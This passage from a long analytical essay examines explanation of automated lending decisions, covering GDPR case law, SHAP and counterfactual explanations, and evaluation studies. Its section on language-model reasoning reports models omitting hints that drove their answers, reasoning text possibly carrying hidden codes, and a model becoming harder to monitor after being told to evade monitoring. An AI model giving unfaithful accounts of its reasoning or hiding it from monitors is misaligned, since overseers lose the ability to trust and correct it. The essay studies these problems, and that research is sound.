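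The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what an explanation under the GDPR must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency gave her only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain the logic of the assessment, the agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to disclose nothing more.

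In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the agency. The agency gave CK nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then took the City to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court saw clear signs that the agency's information was false, because it showed her to have very good credit while the actual assessment had led to a refusal. A court-appointed expert wanted the agency to hand over the data it had processed, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

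The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which was neither the agency's position nor the expert's. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

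A counterfactual explanation could work very well for the loan applicant. If the bank writes that the system would have recommended acceptance without the existing debt, he will see the mistake at once, but the officer couldn't tell from the same sentence that the debt was gone. However, several counterfactual explanations can be true of one refusal. If the bank writes that two more years in his job would have changed the result, he learns nothing about the debt. The judgment doesn't settle which explanation a company must choose. He would be wise to ask for his data as well, because the Court said that checking whether data are correct belongs to the general right of access in Article 15, not to the right to an explanation.

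Austrian law generally ruled out access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. That may not include the formula.

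The procedure is slow. More than five years after the 2019 ruling, CK was still in court over a €10 contract. In March 2026 the Court ruled that a company may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. This shouldn't affect applicants who want to understand why they were turned down, but it gives a reluctant company another ground for contesting their requests.

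### What authorities may see in confidence

Information that is too sensitive for applicants can still go to public authorities. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the AI Act puts into practice what the legal scholar Frank Pasquale calls qualified transparency, in which expert bodies may inspect a system in depth but must keep what they learn confidential.

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, have the widest access. For high-risk systems they can see the provider's documentation and the data it used for training, validation and testing. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the other information have proved insufficient. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and ombudsmen, can see the documentation and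 ask for further tests. Söderlund reads the Act as largely avoiding the dispute over what counts as a trade secret, because the provider must disclose the required information to the authority either way.

This seems a sensible answer to secrecy, but it only works if an authority decides to look. The provider of a loan system may assess its own compliance, so the bank might use the system before any outside expert has examined it. Söderlund also doubts that the authorities will have enough money and expertise, and cites the underfunding of those that enforce the GDPR.

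Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to check the authority's work. In Pasquale's example, the US Federal Trade Commission investigated whether Google had manipulated search results in favour of its own services. It closed the investigation without a lawsuit, despite a recommendation to sue, and published only a short statement. Outsiders could not tell whether the decision was right. In any case, an applicant gains little from such an inspection, since an authority could find the model sound without reviewing his case.

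### Conflicts between audiences

A record that contains everything an auditor might want would overwhelm an officer. With 300 inputs and ninety seconds per application, she would have 0.3 seconds for each input. The usual remedy is to store everything and display a selection, but then someone has to decide what the officer needs to see. A designer might, for example, leave the date of a credit file off a crowded screen.

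Adding accurate detail can also cause trouble. Some designers told Liao and colleagues that explanations exposed reasoning that users found wrong, oversimplified or outdated. One described a product as a "victim of trying to be too transparent". This gives the company a reason to show less, but an overseer may need to know about that reasoning, unless it is harmless and would discourage her from relying on a system that is usually right.

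Helping one person check a score can mean disclosing other people's personal data, and better design cannot fully remove this conflict. The expert's list in the Dun & Bradstreet case would have helped CK check her score, but it consisted of other people's scores. Removing the names protects those people only if nobody can recognise them from the remaining details. The Court let a judge or an authority see such data first, so CK may have to rely on someone else's check.

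Disclosure can also help people game a system. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) quotes a builder of fraud detection software who objects that explaining a blocked transaction also tells fraudsters how to avoid detection. The objection is sound for fraud detection, but it applies less to most reasons for refusing a loan. If applicants learn that existing debt counts against them and pay it off, the bank gets the safer customers it wanted. But if they learn that the system marks down applications sent at three in the morning, they will apply at noon without becoming more likely to repay. The risk is therefore greatest for inputs that applicants can change without changing how likely they are to repay. One may also doubt whether a bank should refuse loans on such grounds.

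Giving each audience its own version also creates a risk that the versions will disagree. The explanation CK received suggested good credit, while the operator received an assessment that led to a refusal. Someone has to compare the technical record with the letter to the customer, because an auditor who saw only one of them would have missed this discrepancy.

### Why organisations invest little in explanation

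Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky gathered the views of 59 people who work on AI transparency in their organisations, 52 through a survey and 7 in interviews. Only 19 of the 52 finished the survey's 48 questions, which means that many of the results rest on very few answers. Most respondents spent between 20% and 50% of their working time on transparency, and they are probably more committed to it than their colleagues.

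Even so, their main motive was to debug models and make them more accurate. Complying with the law and preparing for audits came last. One interviewee said that management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory, and allowed ethical discussions only if they didn't lead to decisions that hurt the business. If a firm wants explanations mainly for debugging, it will build them for developers, and the officer may get a simplified version of an engineer's tool.

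None of the 19 builders who answered the question fully trusted the explanations these tools produce, and 63% actively distrusted them. Interviewees said domain experts often don't admit when they fail to understand an explanation, so developers never hear about it. This distrust gives a firm another reason not to spend money, and a reasonable one if the explanations are misleading.

People affected by AI systems received almost no information. When asked what they currently provide to this group, respondents gave only one answer, that such a person generally "cannot debug a system". When asked about the right way to inform different audiences, half the participants skipped the question, and the interviewees called it "the hardest question" or the "million dollar question".

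The survey predates the AI Act, which may have changed the incentives. More recent evidence comes from developers of large general-purpose models, though their public disclosures differ from explaining a single loan decision. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives IBM 95 points out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to seek a high one. Firms that sell mainly to businesses scored above average, as did those that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Demand from customers and regulators could explain this, but it could also be that more open companies are more willing to sign.

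### Needs that remain to be studied

These studies of needs drew on designers, publications, graders and software builders. None sampled people a system had made a decision about. Faas and colleagues cite a similar workshop with unemployment consultants, who are also staff rather than the people being advised.

The studies also recorded what people said they needed at a single point in time. The graders asked for confidence scores after 20 minutes with the system, and nobody tested whether the scores would have led them to the errors. By her sixth month, a bank officer may have learned where the system goes wrong, or she may have stopped looking for errors. To find out, researchers could follow a bank's officers from their first day, record which information they open, and check, for every recommendation that later proves wrong, what information would have revealed the error, which may often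 be something no officer had thought to ask for.

In an experiment, a bank could randomly assign refused applicants to receive a letter with reasons only, reasons and a counterfactual explanation, or reasons and the data used, with dates. Researchers would choose the applicants from all refusals, because those who complain already suspect something, and would check every file against original documents to learn which contained errors. If 5% of refusals rest on a factual error, 1,000 applicants per type of letter would include about 50 such cases. That is enough to distinguish a letter that helps applicants find 60% of the errors from one that helps them find 30%, but not 40% from 30%. The bank would also have to correct the errors that the researchers found and the applicants missed.

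## Whether an explanation reports what the system did

Suppose the loan system recommends refusal mainly because the applicant's postcode covers an area where many borrowers have fallen behind. A separate program writes the reasons the officer sees and lists existing debt first. The officer finds this convincing, since lenders do worry about debt and the file shows some. But if she could rerun the system with the debt set to zero, it would still recommend refusal, whereas with a different postcode it would not.

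This explanation has high plausibility, meaning that it seems convincing to a person, but low faithfulness, because it doesn't report what determined the output. An explanation such as "the application arrived at three in the morning" may be faithful yet sound absurd. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the data are true. In the original example, "existing debt" was a faithful reason even though the man had repaid the debt, because the system relied on the old file that listed it.

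Rerunning the system with one input changed is the most direct test of faithfulness, but it can mislead. If the debt and the postcode are each enough for a refusal, changing either one alone makes no difference, and a tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester has to change inputs in combination, and then needs a rule for deciding how much each input contributed to the result.

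### Dividing a score among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input becomes available, taken over every order in which the inputs could become available. With n inputs, the value for input i is

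φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the system's output when only those inputs are available. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Most systems can't run with an input missing, so the software has to substitute a value. It usually takes values from a reference group of other people and averages the results. Suppose a loan system uses only income and debt to produce a risk score from 0 to 100, and the man scores 80. The bank could compare him with all its borrowers or only with borrowers in his line of work.

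| | Compared with all borrowers | Compared with his line of work |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither input | 20 | 40 |
| Score with income only | 50 | 50 |
| Score with debt only | 30 | 70 |
| Score with both | 80 | 80 |
| Income's share | 40 | 10 |
| Debt's share | 20 | 30 |

In the comparison with all borrowers, income raises the score from 20 to 50 if it comes first, a gain of 30 points, and from 30 to 80 if it comes after debt, a gain of 50. The average gain is 40. Debt adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 20. These two averages add up to 60, the difference between the man's score and the group's average score. In the comparison with people in his line of work, income adds 10 points in either order and debt adds 30.

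The main reason is therefore low income in one column and debt in the other, even though the system, applicant and score are the same. Both are correct, because the man earns less than the bank's typical borrower but about as much as his colleagues, among whom his debt stands out. The officer won't see which comparison was used unless a designer included it on the screen, and an officer who reads "low income" has less reason to open the credit file. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) makes the same point about neural networks, where a relevant input can become irrelevant when the baseline changes.

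The result also depends on how the software fills gaps. Suppose the system has the man's postcode but bases the score only on debt, and people in his area tend to have large debts. The average score is 40 and his is 80. If the software draws debts from the whole reference group, adding his postcode changes nothing, so postcode gets 0 and debt gets 40. If it draws only from people with the same postcode, adding the postcode raises the expected score to, say, 60. Postcode then gets 10 and debt gets 30. An auditor looking for discrimination by area would see an effect of postcode only in the second report.

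*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the two procedures agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. Borrowing from the whole group seems more faithful here because it gives no credit to an input that the system ignores. However, it also gives the system data describing people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job, and the output for such a person may be close to meaningless. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish the reference group and the treatment of missing inputs with every result. A bank could show the same information in one line on the officer's screen.

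With 300 inputs, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets to average over, so for many kinds of model the software averages over a sample of them and reports an estimate.

### Explanations that disagree

SHAP is one of many attribution methods, and they often produce different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods produce conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy making denial more likely and another showed it making denial less likely.

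Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. They measured, among other things, whether two methods chose the same top inputs, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on the direction of each effect. The methods disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 inputs each than on criminal defendants with seven inputs each. They disagreed most on news articles, where every word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank. On images, two methods that scored whole patches agreed closely, while two that scored single pixels had almost no rank correlation (0.001).

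In a follow-up survey, data scientists and researchers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is unfaithful. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is right is usually ill-posed, because each answers a different question. The table of shares for income and debt supports this view. But someone who has to decide about a loan needs an answer to a particular question, and most of the people choosing the method couldn't say which question it answered.

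A provider could also exploit this freedom. Krishna and colleagues cite studies showing that developers can manipulate explanations from common methods, including SHAP, to make a biased model appear fair. Sarpong and Commey cite others in which the explanation changed almost arbitrarily while the predictions stayed nearly the same. An auditor who suspects that a model uses a forbidden input therefore can't rely on explanations from the provider's own software to check, and needs access to the model itself.

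### What an attribution cannot guarantee

People often read an attribution as advice. If debt contributed 40 points to a risk score, for example, they may infer that paying off some debt would lower the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference has no general guarantee for a large family of methods that includes SHAP.

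The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference group, as they do in the table. It is linear if, in a model that only adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own. For the theorem to apply, the model must also belong to a class flexible enough to include simple bent lines, as neural networks do.

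Two hypothetical models show why the guarantee fails. Both use only debt, give a man with €8,000 of debt a score of 80, and average 40 over the reference group. Completeness therefore requires both to attribute 40 points to debt, the difference between the two figures. In the first model, the score is still rising with debt at €8,000, so paying off €500 lowers the man's score. In the second, the score has peaked and is falling, perhaps because the people with the largest debts in the training data were homeowners who repaid, so paying off €500 raises it. Nobody could tell from the 40 points which effect a repayment would have, because that figure depends on how the model scores people with quite different debts.

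Bilodeau and colleagues state the result for a test that uses only the attribution to distinguish between two possible behaviours, such as "more debt raises the score here" and "more debt lowers it here". If the test is guaranteed to identify one behaviour correctly at least 70% of the time, its guaranteed rate for the other can be no higher than 30%, which is no better than guessing with a biased coin.

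This is a worst case over all possible models, and the methods might do better on real ones. The researchers trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and tested whether explanation methods could show if raising or lowering an input, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, did little better than guessing. Some simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the example did better on tables of data, but not on images.

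Despite the theorem, SHAP still correctly divides up the difference between the man and the reference group, but this division doesn't answer the question that he and the officer are likely to ask. To answer it, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the changes of interest. This takes little compute for a loan system. Trying 20 values for each of 300 inputs takes 6,000 runs. Trying every pair of inputs takes about 18 million, which is slower but would uncover cases in which either of two inputs was enough for a refusal.

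In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in a definite order. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can rely on either, and chance events in training decide which. In their example, a credit model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP could rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first in the rest. They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

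The even split applies to interchangeable inputs, and real pairs will often be less balanced. The result also concerns each input's overall importance in a model, not its share in a single refusal. More importantly, an unstable ranking can be faithful, since each retrained model may use the inputs differently. The instability matters to an applicant who submits identical data in March and June and is told the reason is income the first time and debt the second. It also matters to a regulator who wants to know why the bank refuses people in general.

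Caraker and colleagues propose averaging each input's attribution over at least 25 models before ranking the inputs, which cuts reversals to below 1% and reports near-equal inputs as ties. That seems right for a regulator's general question. But if the bank uses only one of the 25 models, the average includes 24 that had no part in refusing this man.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, so it doesn't have to divide responsibility for the result among the inputs. Anyone with access to the system can check the explanation by making the change and rerunning the system, so it is easy to make one faithful in this narrow sense.

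The Dun & Bradstreet judgment left open which one a company must choose when several are true. Suppose a system refuses anyone whose debt exceeds €2,000 for each year in their present job, and the man appears to owe €8,000 after one year. All of these statements are true:

- He would have been accepted with a debt of €2,000.
- He would have been accepted after four years in his job.
- He would have been accepted with a debt of €4,000 and two years in his job.

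With 300 inputs there could be thousands of counterfactual explanations. Software commonly picks the smallest change, but whether paying off €6,000 is a smaller change than three more years of work depends on how the programmer converts euros into years. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, note that these explanations also depend on which changes the software regards as possible and how it treats related inputs. For example, a programmer who forbids changes to age should probably also forbid adding four years in a job, because the man would get older in that time.

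Someone who wants to hide a reason could choose another true counterfactual. If a different postcode would also have changed the result, the bank could tell the man only about his job. Giving several counterfactuals that involve different inputs would make this harder. A rule could also require the bank to report, for each recorded debt, whether correcting or removing it would have changed the result. That would have helped this applicant more than the mathematically smallest change.

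### Models that need no separate explanation

All these problems come from describing a complicated model with something simpler. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that organisations should use models people can read directly. One example is a table that assigns points for debt, income and time in a job. The officer can add up the points herself, and the explanation is faithful because the system uses the same calculation.

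Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, making the model unnecessary. She concludes that any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader can't tell which. She also disputes that readable models are less accurate than complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, as loan data do. Her best-known example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the proprietary tool in the *Loomis* case.

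The usual defence of complex models is that they are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues say of deep neural networks. This is hard to dispute for images and text, where a single pixel or word means little. For loans, each bank could find out by training a complex model and a readable one on its own data. Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems a modest request, because a provider can't claim to need the complexity without having made that comparison, and it loses nothing by publishing the result.

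Other objections concern what readability achieves. A table of points with 300 rows is readable only in principle. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing a model's mistakes. A readable model can also give arbitrary reasons. Caraker and colleagues show that Lasso, a standard way to shorten a linear model, is an extreme case because it can keep one of two correlated inputs and drop the other entirely. A bank's table might then include income and omit the debt ratio, or the reverse, with almost the same accuracy. The officer would know exactly what the system did, but she wouldn't know that an almost equally accurate system would have given the man a different reason.

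The case for readable models in lending is stronger than these objections. Readable models don't solve every problem, but the results on attribution show that explaining a black box adds new ones. The case is weaker for systems that process free text, because there is often no readable model of similar quality.

### The reasoning text of language models

A bank could also give the whole application to a language model and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Many current language models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary words, before they answer. This text could omit the deciding factor, or justify an answer that the model's internal calculations had already settled, even though it looks like an ideal explanation because it is readable and produced on the way to the answer.

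Researchers usually test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change. They then check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers where it does. For the loan system, a tester could add a note that a senior manager thinks the bank should refuse, and see whether the reasoning mentions the manager or only the debt.

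In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and were not clearly related to model size.

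Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged a supposed leak of the answer key 79.4% of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for oversight because a bank might want to detect deference to an expert or to an earlier decision, which is easy to miss.

The figures don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. When Young retested DeepSeek-R1, he got 74.8% rather than the earlier 39%. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified acknowledgements in the same data in three ways and got 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. One model ranked first by one method and seventh by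 another. Some methods counted any mention of the hint, while others required the reasoning to depend on it.

The officer is likely to see only the final answer, even when the chain of thought is faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of 10,506 switched answers, the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither acknowledged it. A bank that keeps the reasoning text would therefore have much better evidence than one that keeps only the letter.

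Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness, since any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, and when models had more room to reason, they mentioned hints in up to 90% of cases. They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the text false. But an overseer who reads three accurate remarks about debt and nothing about the manager's note has still missed the reason for the refusal. The omission matters most when the missing factor is one the bank would reject.

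*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also gives more direct evidence in favour of models' own explanations. In its experiments, other AI models predicted how a model would answer related questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This suggests that the explanations contain information about how models decide. But about two thirds of the wrong predictions remained even for those models, so the result gives little reason to rely on a single explanation of one refusal.

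Hints reveal only one way for reasoning text to fail. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three, each of which needs its own test:

- The text may rationalise an answer that the model had already reached. The hint test looks for this.
- The model may need to produce text in order to calculate, while the words themselves don't describe the calculation. Researchers can delete or alter parts of the text and see whether the answer changes as it should.
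- The wording may carry a hidden code. Researchers can rephrase the text without changing its meaning and see whether the model does worse.

Davies and Bearman found that none of the leading US developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports results for all three tests. The tests also need checking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one known to be more faithful, on several measures that don't require a planted hint. One measure was how far the answer shifted when researchers removed the reasoning. The shift should have been larger for the more faithful model, but it was smaller.

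Reasoning text may also become less informative as models improve. Davies and Bearman report that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and that OpenAI describes a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A loan system has no such instruction, but if its model needs less text to reach an answer, that text may be less likely to include the deciding factor.

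### Inspecting the model's internals

Researchers with access to a model's weights can investigate why it gave an answer without relying on the explanation it generated. At each stage of processing text, a language model produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that learns to recognise a topic from these numbers. They can also alter the activations and see whether the answer changes, which gives stronger evidence because it tests cause and effect.

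In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek 200 pieces of code and asked whether each had a security flaw. Probes recognised from the model's activations whether its reasoning contained steps such as identifying a flaw or tracing the flow of data. But a program that read only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected nothing more than the words the model had just read.

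The intervention was more informative. Li and colleagues removed the component of the activations that the probe associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed a random component. The stated step seems to have had some influence on the answer, but the difference is modest and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

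They also looked for where in the model an authority hint takes effect. They selected questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when told that an expert favoured another option. Then they copied activations from the run without the hint into the run with it, to see whether the correct answer returned. Of seven such tests, only an initial scan gave a positive result, and the locations it identified failed when retested. The reasoning text mentioned the expert in 73% of the cases they examined, but they couldn't establish whether the mention corresponded to what the hint did inside the model. The influence may be spread over the whole network, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

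At present, inspection can support or undermine a specific claim, such as "this step affected the answer", but it can't give the officer a list of reasons. It also requires the model's weights, which the software firm has but the bank may not. In the loan case, its most promising use would be to test an auditor's specific suspicion, such as that the model infers an applicant's ethnicity from his name. The auditor could try to find that information in the activations, remove it and count how many recommendations change.

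### Testing explanations against a known answer

Researchers seldom know the true reason for an output, so they usually can't tell whether an explanation is correct. Simulations avoid this problem by using data that the researchers generated themselves, but they usually involve small models. Hint tests establish that the hint affected the output, but not what else did. None of the work described here has measured how often the explanations of a deployed loan system, with its hundreds of correlated inputs, name the factor that decided a case.

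*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) criticises judging explanations by properties like faithfulness and proposes measuring how much they improve decisions. This is a good argument for the officer, since a faithful explanation that doesn't help her is useless to her. But the applicant has a right to learn the procedure "actually applied" to his data, and an auditor needs to know what the system did. An unfaithful explanation doesn't give them this information, even if it leads to better lending.

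To run the missing test, a provider could train a copy of its loan model on data with some outcomes altered so that an otherwise irrelevant input, such as the branch that received the application, affects certain applicants. Researchers would then rerun each refusal with a different branch. If the recommendation changes, the branch was decisive, and they would check whether it is one of the two reasons on the officer's screen. They would also count how often the screen lists the branch when changing it makes no difference. With 400 decisive cases, they could estimate the share of explanations that include the branch to within five percentage points.

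The test should include harder versions. One would plant a reason that correlates with income, to see whether the explanation gives income as the reason instead. Another would plant two reasons that are each enough for a refusal. Changing only one would leave the refusal in place, so the researchers would have to change both together. For a language model, they could plant a sentence in the application. They would have to run each application several times, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

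A planted reason may be easier to detect than one the model picked up from real lending records, where influences are weaker and harder to separate. Even if explanations named the branch in 95% of decisive cases, they could still be much less accurate for real refusals. The bank would have good grounds to remove the reasons from the officer's screen if the rate were 40%.

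## How the quality of an explanation is measured

A faithful explanation still fails if the officer misreads it. Premise 2 is that she takes "existing debt" to mean what the system computed. Researchers have used four kinds of measure to find out how well an explanation serves its reader:

- Satisfaction: does she like the explanation, find it helpful, or trust the system more because of it?
- Felt understanding: does she think she understands how the system reached its recommendation?
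- Prediction: can she say what the system would recommend for another applicant, or for this one if he had less debt?
- Decisions: does she decide more applications correctly with the explanation than without it?

A questionnaire measures officers' satisfaction with an explanation and their sense of understanding in a minute or two. Measuring how accurate their decisions are requires many cases with known answers and a lot of their time. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

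### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues tested understanding with a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit, a setting close to the loan case. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The participants generally read the explanations correctly, but they rarely noticed when an explanation lacked the information needed to answer a question. Four saw that a factor had lowered the score and concluded that increasing it would raise the score, although Bilodeau and colleagues had proved that attributions can't guarantee this kind of inference. Seven thought that the factors in a counterfactual explanation were the most important ones behind the original score.

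In an online experiment, 316 people answered ten questions about two new applicants. For six of the questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had seen only a feature attribution and a short note about it answered 67.6% of the four answerable questions correctly, but only 49.3% of all ten, which implies about 37% for the six unanswerable ones. An officer like these participants would correctly name debt as the main reason for a refusal, but might then wrongly assure the applicant that paying off €500 would help.

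Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. When the interviewees saw three kinds side by side, they often stuck to a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot worked better. It pointed out when an explanation could not answer a question, then supplied one that could. People who had practised with it scored 76.0% on the ten questions, which they answered without it. They had spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, which may account for part of the gain. But people whose chatbot only pointed out the limits took almost as long and scored 61.5%.

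### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation for explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, experts do the real task; for example, loan officers decide loan applications. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a formal property of the explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, and use it as a stand-in for quality without involving people in the test.

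Each level costs less than the one before and gives weaker evidence. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider measuring a formal property most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters, though it may also be acceptable for a method that is still immature. For example, a provider who claims that two reasons are better than ten because they are shorter needs evidence that officers do better with two.

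A simplified task has to keep whatever makes the real one difficult. If officers have ninety seconds per file, an experiment without a time limit may favour an explanation they would not have time to finish reading. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest building a large table of how well each explanation method performs on each real task, to discover which tasks resemble each other. The table would be very useful, but very expensive to build because every cell needs its own experiment.

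### How many papers test explanations with people

Most studies of explainable AI seem not to test their explanations with anyone outside the laboratory. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research publications, for titles and abstracts with terms like "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. Of these, 253 also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers.

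The figure is probably too low, because Suh and colleagues counted the other 18,001 papers as untested without reading them. Their search terms leave out "user study" and "participants", so the search would miss, for example, *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), which reports experiments with almost 300 people but has none of the required phrases in its title or abstract.

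Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had undercounted tenfold, only 7% of papers would have tested explanations with users. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five did so. By either figure, most papers offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanation. Some papers don't need such evidence, because they use explanations for scientific discovery and experts can check the discovery itself.

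Existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some others relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only a yes-or-no question about whether they found a method explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, for instance one with grammatical mistakes.

### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

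Buçinca and colleagues compared a real decision with a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for it. Both experiments used 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system answered correctly 75% of the time. Its explanations were either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

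In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In the real task, 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
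| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the real task, people preferred the list of ingredients and trusted it more, yet they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. Neither the proxy task's accuracy scores nor people's ratings of how well they understood showed this difference. The ratings were slightly higher with explanations than without (3.84 against 3.67 on a five-point scale), but did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

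Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. A bank that asks its officers to talk through their decisions may therefore find them more careful than they normally are.

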